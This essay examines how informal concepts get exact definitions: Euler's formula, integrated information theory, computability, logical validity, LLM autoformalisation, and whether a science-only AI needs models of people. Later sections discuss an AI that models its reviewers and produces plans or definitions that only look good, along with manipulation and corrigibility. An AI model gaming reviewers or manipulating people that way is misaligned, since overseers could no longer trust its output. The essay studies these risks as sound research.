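In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that solids with flat faces seem to obey V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos follows an imaginary class arguing about exceptions that mathematicians found later. One exception is a picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Each of its four sides has four faces, and its front and back slope so that the joints at the corners count as edges.

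One response is to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude frames. Lakatos called this monster-barring. At the extreme, a polyhedron is defined as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which makes Euler's theorem true by definition and useless.

Another response is to let the frame count as a polyhedron but restrict the theorem, for example to solids without dents or holes. That is safe but gives up too much. A cube with a small cube cut out of one corner has a dent, yet it gives 14 − 21 + 9 = 2. Lakatos's class finds a better restriction by looking at a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

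1. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat, as if it were made of rubber. Since one face is gone, V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, and the total again stays the same.
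4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The frame fails at step 1 because it won't lie flat after one face is removed. So the theorem should cover the solids that do lie flat after this, including the cube with the missing corner.

The third response is to change the concept. If a polyhedron is defined as a surface rather than a solid, the formula becomes V − E + F = 2 − 2h, where h is the number of holes that go through it. The frame has one hole, so 0 is the right answer. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity, another of the exceptions, gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 because it has two separate surfaces that contribute 2 each.

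A frame with a flat front and back shows why the proof matters. If the front and back each count as one ring-shaped face, the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so Euler's formula holds, but only by accident. Step 2 of the proof reveals this because a line from a ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without dividing the face. Adding one such line on the front and one on the back changes the total to 16 − 26 + 10 = 0.

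Mathematicians could treat the frame as a discovery because the new concept also gave the right number for many other shapes, and they had a proof of why it did. It also helped that little depended on what "polyhedron" had meant before.

### The conscious grid

People care much more about what "conscious" means. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, measures consciousness by a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is the information in a system as a whole that its parts don't have separately. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, restated an early version like this:

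1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix B's current state, set A's at random, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies. Then do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results.
3. Repeat this for every possible division. Choose the division with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part. That total is Φ.

Φ is 2 bits for two switches that copy each other's positions and 0 for two switches that don't affect each other.

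Aaronson then described a system that scores extremely high. It takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. CDs and DVDs use this calculation to correct errors. It makes every group of outputs depend on every group of inputs as strongly as possible. All ways of dividing the system tie, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Aaronson broke the tie by calculating only half of the values and storing each one twice. Intuitively, this halved the integration, but Φ was now well defined and equal to half the information in the system. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain.

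In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes and answers a 14-page reply in which Tononi accepted that a large enough network of simple logic gates is conscious. Tononi added that the network could be an ordinary square grid. The gates are XOR gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1. A grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a trillion gates would have a Φ of around a million.

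Aaronson relies on clear cases. Waking people are conscious, and rocks and walls are not. Because nobody can measure consciousness directly, he considers agreement with such cases "basically the only test available to us". If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer. We could accept a surprising result about fish or coma patients, but not about the cases that give the word "conscious" its meaning.

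Integrated information theory starts from properties that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified, and derives requirements for a physical system from them. Tononi and Koch (2015) want to test the theory on people first and extrapolate later. The theory offers an explanation of why removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, although the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion. The cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently, so its Φ should be low. When researchers stimulate the cortex of a conscious person with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform, as the theory predicts. Tononi gives the hunch that grids aren't conscious no more weight than the old certainty that the Sun goes round the Earth.

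Aaronson objected that this evidence relies on the same kind of intuition, because the cerebellum might have a rich consciousness that it can't report. If we may assume that it doesn't, we may assume the same about a grid. A reader answered that the theory is supposed to identify which parts of the brain belong to the consciousness that does the reporting, and that removing the cerebellum tests this. That seems right, but the evidence then supports the theory only as an account of human brains. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, add that the results with magnetic pulses fit weaker versions of the theory, and arguably rival theories, equally well.

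Everyone in this exchange agrees that the grid has a high Φ, so calculating Φ more carefully can't settle the matter. Suppose one rule counts a system as conscious whenever its Φ is high, and another also requires that the system can learn. The two rules could agree about every person, awake or asleep, and still disagree about the grid. The first rule is simpler, but the second fits Aaronson's clear cases. In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019), the philosopher Adam Pautz suggests that a theory that fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals might deserve acceptance despite strange predictions. The grid is a decisive counterexample only for someone who already considers grids clear cases of systems that aren't conscious.

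It is hard to say whether they should be. Another of Aaronson's readers, Adam McKenty, pointed out that people learned what heat is by feeling many hot things, but each person directly experiences only one consciousness. Someone who had only ever felt heat from an electric kettle might think it obvious that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug.

The definition has also changed since 2014. Under the early version, a long row of gates has a tiny Φ, so Aaronson asked why a grid should be conscious and a row not. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved in Lean that in version 4.0 even a ring of gates can have an enormous Φ. Each gate in the ring is on at the next step if an odd number of gates among itself and its next two clockwise neighbours are on now. Three is odd, so if all the gates are on, they stay on forever.

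Version 4.0 uses one number to decide whether a system is a candidate for consciousness and another, now called Φ, to measure how much consciousness it has. The whole ring scores above 4 on the first number and every smaller part of it scores below 4, so the theory's rules select the whole ring. This holds for any ring of at least eight gates, provided the number of gates isn't a multiple of three. Φ is the sum of contributions from parts of the ring and from overlaps between those parts. In a ring of 20 gates, at least 81 arcs pass through each gate, and every group of two or more of these arcs adds to Φ. Mayeux's lower bound for Φ is therefore about 27 million for 20 gates and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. The ring meets all of the theory's stated requirements, much as the discrete metric meets the axioms for distance. Mayeux takes no position on whether the ring is conscious.

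Barrett and colleagues try to make such results less troubling by arguing that a high Φ need not mean more consciousness in every sense. An inactive grid never changes, so its experience wouldn't either, and according to the theory it would experience only empty space. They would describe consciousness by several quantities, such as average Φ, how much its contents vary and how complex they are, and the grid would score high only on the first. This makes the result less absurd, but they admit that it is then unclear what Φ itself measures.

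Pautz had raised this problem earlier. "Level of consciousness" could refer to how intense an experience is, how complex, how precise, or how much of it a person can use in thinking. Staring at a blank wall is neither intense nor complex, yet Tononi counts it as highly conscious. Precision and use in thinking have maximum values, but Φ doesn't. If none of these is the intended concept, nobody can check whether Φ matches it. In *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, Pruss (2024) suggests that Φ may not measure integration properly, so the counterexamples might refute the formula but not the idea that integration matters. Aaronson's trick fits this suggestion, since it made Φ well defined and large by reducing integration.

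Researchers still disagree about whether integrated information theory is scientific. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) argues that its core claims are "untestable even in principle". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, reply that it explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. The two sides probably have different claims in mind, because the theory's predictions about anaesthesia can be tested, but nobody has proposed a way to test whether a grid is conscious. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, say that nobody has computed Φ for any physical system. They consider it undefined for brains, because the formula applies only if a system's next state depends only on its present one.

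Aaronson half-seriously proposed using two terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness". That would end the argument about the word "consciousness", but people also use the word to decide how to treat things, and having two terms wouldn't settle whether a grid matters morally. One reader asked whether Tononi would rather see someone destroy a grid or a living human cerebellum. Another replied that a grid that experiences only empty space can't suffer, so its consciousness might not matter morally.

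### Turing's clerk

Aaronson complained that he could find no derivation of Φ from the properties of experience. Alan Turing's work on computability is an example of a successful argument of this kind.

Around 1934 Alonzo Church proposed defining a calculable function as one expressible in his own notation. According to a letter Church wrote the following year, Gödel found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested starting from axioms that stated the generally accepted properties of calculability. Church replied that if Gödel could offer any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would prove that it was included in his own. Gödel had no counterexample to Church's definition, but he lacked a reason to believe that it captured the concept. We now know that the other standard definitions would not have supplied a counterexample, because they all agree with Church's.

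Turing supplied one in 1936 by considering what a clerk does when calculating on squared paper:

- The clerk uses a limited number of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart.
- The clerk can take in only a few squares at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- Only a limited number of states of mind matter. A clerk who takes a break can write down how to continue, and a note can do the work of a state of mind.
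- At each step, the clerk's state of mind and the visible symbols determine what the clerk writes and where the clerk looks next.

A simple machine with a table of instructions can carry out each such step, so it can calculate whatever the clerk can. The clerk can also follow the machine's table, given enough paper and time. Anyone who has done long division can judge whether these claims about clerks are true, which is much easier than judging whether Church's notation captures everything calculable. Gödel accepted Turing's analysis.

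Turing used the definition to prove a surprising result, that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. David Hilbert had hoped to find such a method. Mathematicians took the result as a discovery about calculation rather than a defect in the definition, because the argument about the clerk left no restriction that they could plausibly remove.

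Gödel later objected to one of the restrictions. In a 1972 note, he argued that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This doesn't undermine the definition if the intended concept is following fixed rules, though it would matter if the concept were the much vaguer one of everything a mind could ever work out.

### Squeezing validity between two exact concepts

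In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel found a way to show that an informal concept, logical validity, applies to exactly the same cases as a formal one. Informally, a sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever things it is about. For example, "if there is somebody whom everyone loves, then everyone loves somebody" is valid. The reverse isn't, because if Ann and Ben are the only people and each loves only the other, then everyone loves somebody but nobody is loved by everyone.

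The usual exact definition calls a sentence valid if it is true in every structure whose objects form a set. This could be too generous. The collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so a sentence might be true in every set-sized structure and false of that collection. Kreisel ruled this out with three premises:

1. If a sentence is derivable in a standard proof system, it is informally valid.
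2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every set-sized structure.
3. If a sentence is true in every set-sized structure, it is derivable.

The first two premises rest on the informal concept. Accepting premise 1 requires seeing that the axioms and rules could never lead to a sentence that is false under some reading. Premise 2 holds because set-sized structures are among the cases that the informal concept covers. Premise 3 is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, a purely mathematical result. If a sentence is informally valid, then it is true in every set-sized structure by premise 2, so it is derivable by premise 3, and any derivable sentence is informally valid by premise 1. The three properties therefore apply to the same sentences, and showing this doesn't require an exact definition of informal validity.

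The argument needs a theorem like premise 3 to show that its two bounds coincide. Second-order logic, which also allows statements about "every property", has no such theorem under its standard reading. No proof system can derive all of its valid sentences, so the two bounds remain different.

The philosopher Peter Smith has objected that Kreisel's informal concept was already fairly refined. Most people would accept "Ann is a widow, so Ann has been married" as a valid argument. But if "widow" could mean anything, the argument could have a true premise and a false conclusion, so premise 2 fails for the everyday concept. Kreisel's argument works for validity that depends only on words like "every" and "not", and somebody had to choose that concept before the argument could be applied to it.

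For consciousness, the outer bounds are easy to find. Waking adults are conscious, and both Aaronson and Tononi's side agree that a grain of sand isn't. But no theorem connects these bounds, and nearly every disputed case lies between them.

### Bounds on an ordinary sentence

Even without such a theorem, bounds can be useful. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use them to translate ordinary sentences into formulas that a computer can check. Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model suggests four formulas, which require the following of every request:

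- mutual TLS (both computers prove their identity with certificates) and a signed token that permits payments
- mutual TLS and an approved network address
- mutual TLS
- valid credentials of any kind

A program called a solver finds that each of the first two formulas implies the third, and that the third implies the fourth. A formula is *sufficient* if every system that meets it also meets the original sentence, so the company that runs the service can safely enforce it. A formula is *necessary* if every system that meets the original sentence also meets the formula, so customers can safely rely on it.

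Both directions have a trivial answer. The formula "false" is always sufficient, because no system meets it and so no bad system does. The formula "true" is always necessary, because every system meets it. Acar and Goldweber include both as starting points for the search, but if the search finds nothing better, the program should report that it has no formalisation rather than present either one as a result. They also want to exclude formulas that the context makes impossible. If the service runs on an open network where some legitimate requests come from unapproved addresses, the second formula can never hold, so it is only vacuously sufficient.

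The search then moves between neighbouring formulas. To decide whether mutual TLS alone is enough, it checks the systems that only this weaker formula allows, which use mutual TLS but let some requests through without a token. A language model classifies these systems as authenticated or not. They don't count as authenticated if the company must follow card-industry rules that require proof of permission to make payments. In that context, mutual TLS with a token is both the strongest necessary formula and the weakest sufficient one, so the sentence has one meaning among the candidates.

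In another context, the rules require two independent layers of protection. Either of the first two formulas is then sufficient, but only mutual TLS is necessary. Systems with mutual TLS and some other second layer meet the necessary condition but neither sufficient one, which is a reason to ask the rule's author whether they are acceptable.

But the model's verdict on the necessary bound is questionable, because a signed token and an approved address also seem to count as two layers. If they do, a system could meet the requirement without mutual TLS, and customers who relied on it having mutual TLS could be wrong.

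The guarantees depend on verdicts like this one. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that their method never selects an unsafe formula if the model never wrongly accepts a step. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the bounds only get looser. The model's verdicts thus play the same role as Kreisel's first two premises, and no proof checker can confirm them.

In tests on Amazon Web Services security requirements, experts judged the selected formula safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the most common candidate formula gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases. Asking the same model about each candidate separately, without comparing neighbours, also gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a further 152 cases, people checked only the selections that a language model had flagged as suspicious and found three unsafe ones, so there may have been more among the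 unchecked selections.

### Language models that attack and repair definitions

Mathematicians improved Euler's theorem by finding counterexamples and responding to them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models can improve definitions of everyday concepts in the same way. They chose 20 concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie", and wrote a simple definition of each. They defined a friend, for example, as "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

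Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in early rounds. On average they accepted 32% of them, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 between the model and the majority of the human raters. It was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of human raters, so the model agreed with the majority at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, when a person and the model disagreed, the model was usually the one that had accepted the counterexample (96 of 108 times).

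Everyone accepted one counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun: a stressed professional playing poker without enjoying it. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus 4.5 accepted it because psychologists and ordinary speakers call this a game, but four of the five people said it wasn't a game. As with the grid, they disagreed about the case itself, so it couldn't show whether the definition was wrong.

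The longest chains ran for 50 rounds and mixed three other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Accuracy, as Opus 4.5 rated it, improved modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and since it was more lenient than the human raters, the true share may well have been lower. So the models kept revising definitions to fix cases that weren't real problems. Letting them see the earlier rounds didn't help.

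Drucker and Mahowald had told the models not to simply list exceptions, but the later definitions increasingly read like lists. Lakatos's class could do better than a list because they could see which step of Cauchy's proof failed for the picture frame. A definition of "friend" has no proof behind it, which may be partly why the models kept adding clauses. But philosophers don't have such a proof either, and Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play 50 rounds under the same conditions. All four models are also out of date. Newer ones may be better at finding counterexamples, though whether make-believe is a game would still depend on what people mean by "game".

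## Whether avoiding degenerate definitions requires knowing what people meant

A science-only AI would have no representation of what people mean by "game", "agent" or anything else. Whether this would stop it from finding good definitions depends on an argument with four premises:

1. A list of desiderata usually has several satisfiers.
2. Choosing the right one takes information that is not in the list.
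3. That information concerns what people meant.
4. An AI can obtain it only by modelling people.

If all four are true, such a system will sometimes return a degenerate definition, no matter how good it is at mathematics, and will have no way to detect that it has done so.

The first premise holds for many lists of desiderata, though not for Shannon's three conditions. But the argument doesn't need it, because even the only definition that satisfies a list may be the wrong one, as expected utility was for MacDermott and his co-author.

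The second premise is nearly true by definition. If two definitions have every listed property, the list gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But a science-only AI could also consult a proof checker billions of times, which might help.

### What a perfect proof checker leaves out

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a perfect checker helps a program that is supposed to produce valuable mathematics. Valid mathematics is easy to produce. Their short script generated a machine-checked identity that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

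Their model is a game between a generator and an opponent:

- The checker accepts exactly the valid statements, a set F. The valuable statements are a set H inside F. The generator has a list of candidates for H but doesn't know which is right.
- In each round, the opponent reveals one valuable statement. The revealed statements make up the literature, C.
- The generator may ask the checker about any finite number of statements, and then outputs a new one. Its output is either false, trivial (valid but not valuable) or valuable.

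Suppose first that the literature eventually includes every valuable statement, and that the generator should eventually produce exactly the valuable statements it hasn't yet seen. Li and colleagues prove that if all the candidates for H lie in the same F, the generator can do this with the checker only if it could do it without. The checker's answers depend only on F, so they are the same whichever candidate is right.

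For example, let every whole number from 1 up stand for a valid statement. One candidate for the set of valuable statements is all the numbers. Each of the others is all the odd numbers plus the even numbers up to some limit, which may be 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the largest even number in the literature is 20, the limit may be 20, or there may be no limit. A generator that always uses the smallest limit that fits is never right if all numbers are valuable, and one that always treats all numbers as valuable is wrong if there is a limit. The checker can't help because it accepts every number. The general condition for success, from Dana Angluin's work on learning languages, is that every candidate has a finite set of examples that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. The candidate made up of all numbers has no such set.

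A single rejection would help a great deal. If somebody reveals that 100 is not valuable, only 49 candidates are left. Li and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that labelled examples, both valuable and not valuable, make the task possible for every countable list of candidates. A proof checker never identifies a valid statement as not valuable, because it rejects only invalid ones. It does let the generator output everything valid, which covers everything valuable without including any falsehoods, but the valuable statements are then mixed in with a mass of trivial ones.

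Their main theorem is about a literature that never records some valuable statements. Suppose it contains the numbers 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. Either only these numbers are valuable, or all even numbers are and the literature records half of them. The opponent reveals recorded numbers as fast as the generator can output them, so the generator outputs at most half of them before they are revealed. If it outputs only finitely many of the unrecorded even numbers, it covers at most a quarter of all even numbers. If it keeps outputting them, it can also cover the entire unrecorded half, for a total of three quarters. But if only the recorded numbers are valuable, it then outputs infinitely many trivial ones.

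In general, if the literature records a share α of what is valuable, a generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee covering at most α/2, while one allowed infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. The attempts can be rare, since a generator that makes them only in square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) makes 1,000 in the first million rounds and still eventually reaches every unrecorded number.

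The result about the verifier carries over directly to definitions. If F contains the definitions that satisfy a list of desiderata, and H contains those that also capture the intended concept, the verifier gives the same answers whatever that concept is. Li and colleagues call this step easy. The result about trivia carries over much less well, because it assumes an endless supply of valuable statements, while someone who wants to define "agent" can stop after one good definition. The match is closer if we treat each classification, such as "a thermostat is an agent", as a statement. The model then suggests that clear cases of agents may not be enough and that clear cases of non-agents are worth collecting too.

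The bounds also describe a worst case. In another family of candidates, a statement is valuable if a certain stock of abbreviations makes it much shorter. For that family, one well-chosen example rules out every smaller candidate, and the generator needs no trivia when the literature is complete.

### Concepts that exist without people

Li and colleagues treat value as an unknown set, which leaves open whether a program could calculate it from the mathematics. If Lewis is right about natural classes, or Wentworth is right about "True Names", a system might choose among the definitions that satisfy the desiderata by looking for the most natural one, and the third premise would be false.

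There is some evidence for this. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave an agent three axioms of propositional logic (the logic of words like "if" and "not") and one rule of inference, but no theorems, proofs or human language. The agent combined axioms, kept the theorems it reached and practised proving them again. It then added some of them to its toolkit, which it chose in two steps:

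1. It dropped special cases. "A implies A" stays, but "(A implies B) implies (A implies B)" goes.
2. It preferred theorems that it had trouble proving again, because having them ready saves the most work. It estimated its reliability as (m + 1)/(n + 2) after m successes in n attempts, so one success in eight attempts gives 0.2.

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems and proved problems that people had written for a benchmark. The theorems it selected also helped language models prove more when Ota and colleagues put them in the prompt. So at least some of what people find useful in logic is useful for reasons that have nothing to do with people. However, the logic was very small, every symbol in it already had an exact meaning, and Ota and colleagues chose the two selection steps.

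Programs that invent definitions face a similar limit. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1976 rated concepts by hand-written rules, using criteria such as how many examples a concept had. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that learns how to rate concepts instead. A language model writes and improves small rating programs, and the system keeps the ones that lead to more new concepts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that this still judges interest by a single criterion. A concept can also lead to many others without being the one somebody asked for.

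We can't choose between the two distances between ports by asking which is more natural either, but we can choose by asking what the distance is for. Someone who knows that the customer runs ships can add "the path must stay on the surface", and after that only mathematics is needed. So the third premise is too strong as stated. The missing information is often about a purpose, which people can often state without describing what anyone thinks.

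### Concepts that may not

This treatment may not work for some concepts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that manipulation, corrigibility and human agency are among them. He wants an AI that can explain things to people without manipulating what they want, so he needs a way to distinguish advice from manipulation.

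In his account, people draw this line using the intuition that a free choice has no earlier cause. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say he manipulated that person. But real choices do have earlier causes, and the better an observer can predict someone, the less sense the distinction makes. Whether we call something "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends on whether we approve of it.

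Byrnes goes through several proposed definitions and finds a problem with each:

- An AI could avoid making people want anything they wouldn't have wanted if it had done nothing. But telling someone a plain truth can change what they want.
- An AI could be indifferent to what people end up wanting. But Byrnes doubts that it could then explain anything difficult, because a good explainer tries to make the listener understand, and beliefs and desires are entangled.
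- A person could count as an agent if an observer can predict the person's ends but not the means. But someone whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who then thinks of a clever plan to make them, still qualifies.

His current guess is that none of these concepts has a True Name, or at least none that would help with alignment. Wentworth disagrees in the comments. He expects a general intelligence to break problems into subproblems, and the part that works on one subproblem must not take over the parts that work on others. Any capable system would then need a kind of corrigibility among its own parts, and there may be one natural form of it. He admits that this argument gives little idea of what that form is. Byrnes replies that people don't have such separate parts and keep the larger goal at the back of their minds. Wentworth answers that people often lose sight of it.

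A science-only AI might discover corrigibility by studying how problem-solvers work, if Wentworth is right. But if Byrnes is right, even a perfect model of people wouldn't produce a good definition, because their concept is confused. An AI with such a model could imitate their verdicts case by case, but there would be no exact concept behind those verdicts for it to find.

Concepts therefore depend on people to very different degrees. This is a rough ordering, from least to most:

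| Concept | What could decide between rival definitions |
|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | How well each one predicts measurements |
| Distance between ports | A stated purpose, such as planning sea routes |
| Optimisation | Whether it should mean overcoming difficulty or getting more of what one wants, which people have to specify |
| Deception | Partly facts about who ends up with false beliefs, partly custom |
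| Manipulation | Perhaps only people's verdicts on cases |
| Game, friend | How people use the word |

Deception is in the middle. Something like it exists without people, as when orchids attract male wasps by resembling females. But whether a surprise party counts as deception depends on what people mean by the word.

### Reasons to keep an AI from modelling people

The fourth premise matters only if there is a good reason to do without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), and put most weight on independent audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system and reviewers like the plan. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the reviewers, their approval is strong evidence that the plan is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have found a plan that only looks good. They compare the second case to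 a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. Similarly, an AI that knew what mathematicians find elegant could produce an elegant definition that misses the concept.

They also expect that mistakes in building the system will do less harm if it knows little about people. A system that accidentally pursues one goal without limit seems less dangerous if the goal is about puzzles than if it is about human preferences, especially if the mistake reverses the goal. Much of what a system needs to manipulate people is knowledge of the errors they tend to make. Outsiders could also extort a system that cares about human values by threatening those values. And a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

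Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't clear how a system that is excellent at proving theorems would make the future better. They also concede that complete separation is probably impossible, because even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and that modelling people may be the best way to do many tasks well. Most relevant here, they don't see how to automate turning a vague task into an exact one without modelling people, so someone else would have to do that part.

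They mention agent foundations as research that avoids human models. That is true of its mathematics, but the researchers use their own understanding of "agent" to judge whether a definition is good. If a science-only AI replaced them, nobody would make that judgement.

In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discuss whether such a system is feasible. Shah thought it would be very hard to get general scientific reasoning without learning it from people. That still seems reasonable, since the systems that solved Erdős problems learned from human text, and Ota and colleagues' agent, which didn't, works only in propositional logic.

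### Conventions, definitions and examples

An AI can get information from people without a model of their minds. The simplest source is a written convention. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, study how someone who can rank single prizes should rank sets of prizes. Suppose Ann would like both a car and a bicycle, but prefers the car. The set containing only the car is better than the set containing both if she will receive one item and can't influence which. If she can choose the item, the two sets are equally good, and if she gets everything in the set, the set containing both is better. One sentence can settle which of these "set" refers to, and a program can use that sentence as a premise without representing anything about Ann. The conventions that Aletheia lacked when it misread Erdős problems were mostly of this kind.

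For concepts that no short convention settles, people can write a longer definition or give examples. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how well written criteria pass from one language model to another. They used 1,270 criteria for judging texts such as jokes, news pages and peer reviews. For each one:

1. One model read a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labelled texts as meeting it or not.
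2. Another model saw only the texts and labels, and wrote down the criterion it thought had produced them.
3. The first model applied this reconstructed criterion to new texts, and Spangher and colleagues measured how closely the new labels matched those from the original.

They searched for the best wording of each criterion and repeated the test with pairs drawn from 14 models of different sizes. They then checked whether, as models improved, recovery reached the level of simple rules such as "the text contains a question mark".

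| Result | Criteria | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Reached that level | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and a punchline |
| Still rising with the largest models | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levelled off below it | 65 | More often tied to identity and social groups, such as comic voice |

About 5% of the criteria therefore seem hard to put into words that another model can use. Using a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, didn't bring any of the 65 up to the level of the simple rules, and neither did giving the receiving model 90 labelled texts instead of 30. In a separate test, Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the written definitions of 449 criteria. For the two models that benefited, this raised recovery by an average of only 0.006 bits, far less than the difference between two runs of the same test. So examples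 weren't a substitute for a definition here. This is disappointing given Li and colleagues' theorem, though the theorem assumes the learner has a known list of candidates and can see as many examples as it needs.

People often agree about the criteria that models can't pass on to each other. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of these 65 criteria, and in 28 of them people agreed moderately or strongly. Trained annotators mostly agree, for example, about whom a dark joke targets. But among 679 criteria that models did pass on or were making progress toward passing on, people agreed poorly on 53%, including how funny a joke is. Successful transmission is therefore weak evidence that the models have the concept people had in mind. A pair of models can also do well with a wrong rule, such as "longer than average", if both can state it.

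None of these criteria came from physics or agent foundations, so the 5% may not apply there. The result may also be too optimistic for a science-only AI, because all the models in the study were trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Spangher and colleagues note that how much a message conveys depends on what the two sides already share, and that one family of models may need a definition where another needs only the name. A system trained on nothing about people would need no explanation of "the path must stay on the surface", but it would presumably need much more explanation of "comic voice", and that explanation would teach it about people.

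### A person who says no

The remaining option is to let the AI propose definitions and have a person reject the bad ones. This can take far less work if the person judges individual cases instead of whole definitions. Suppose a list of desiderata leaves 30 kinds of case open, so about a billion (2³⁰) classifications satisfy it. A reviewer who judged whole definitions one at a time would need about 500 million verdicts on average to find the right one. But the AI can find a case on which two of these definitions disagree and ask the reviewer only about that case. Thirty answers are then enough, one for each kind of case.

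In practice it would be harder, because someone has to describe each case in terms a person can judge, and people may disagree, as they often did about Drucker and Mahowald's counterexamples.

A reviewer who rejects whole definitions can also end up accepting a wrong one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 definitions that satisfy the desiderata is right, and the reviewer always accepts the right one and rejects 95% of the others. About 50 wrong definitions would still get through, so the first one the reviewer accepts has only about a 2% chance of being right. Repeated rejection selects for definitions that the reviewer fails to catch, even if the AI has learned nothing about the reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a similar effect, which they call "outer-loop optimisation", when developers keep fixing a system until its output passes an audit. They consider this a weaker pressure than that from a system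 that models its reviewers. Such a system could go straight to one of the 50 wrong definitions.

Whether rejections also teach the AI about people depends on how they are used. Discarding bad candidates doesn't change the AI, but if its developers train it on the verdicts, it will gradually learn to predict them and so form a narrow human model. Thirty yes-or-no answers carry at most 30 bits, which can't convey much about anybody's psychology, but they could still reveal a blind spot, for example that the reviewer never checks infinite cases. It seems safer for the reviewer to turn an objection into a new desideratum, so that the AI receives a piece of mathematics instead of a verdict. Ackerman and Ben-David did this when they required that swapping points must not affect a clustering's score.

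Garrabrant and Shah drew a related distinction between feedback on an AI's results and feedback on its reasoning. Feedback on whether a bridge design holds is mostly about bridges, while feedback on how the AI thinks about bridges depends more on the person judging it. Shah guessed, with an invented number, that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about humans tenfold in physics but add perhaps 1% in marketing, where the results already depend on people. Similarly, feedback on a definition of sea distance is mostly about the sea, while feedback on a definition of manipulation is about people even if the reviewer never looks at the reasoning behind it.

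### Dividing the work

So the fourth premise is false for concepts that people can specify with a convention or a stated purpose. It looks most plausible for concepts near the bottom of the ordering. A science-only AI could still do much of the work on any of these concepts.

An AI system could prove what follows from a definition, because the definition is already fixed and a proof checker can confirm each step. AI systems already produce research-level proofs. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. A system could also search for definitions that satisfy the desiderata, test whether they are vacuous, and look for pairs that disagree.

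Proving impossibility needs no model of people either, even when the requirements are about people's preferences. Geist and Endriss had a program examine combinations of 20 requirements for ranking sets of prizes when one item will be drawn from the set. Two of them are:

- *Dominance.* Adding a prize better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse.
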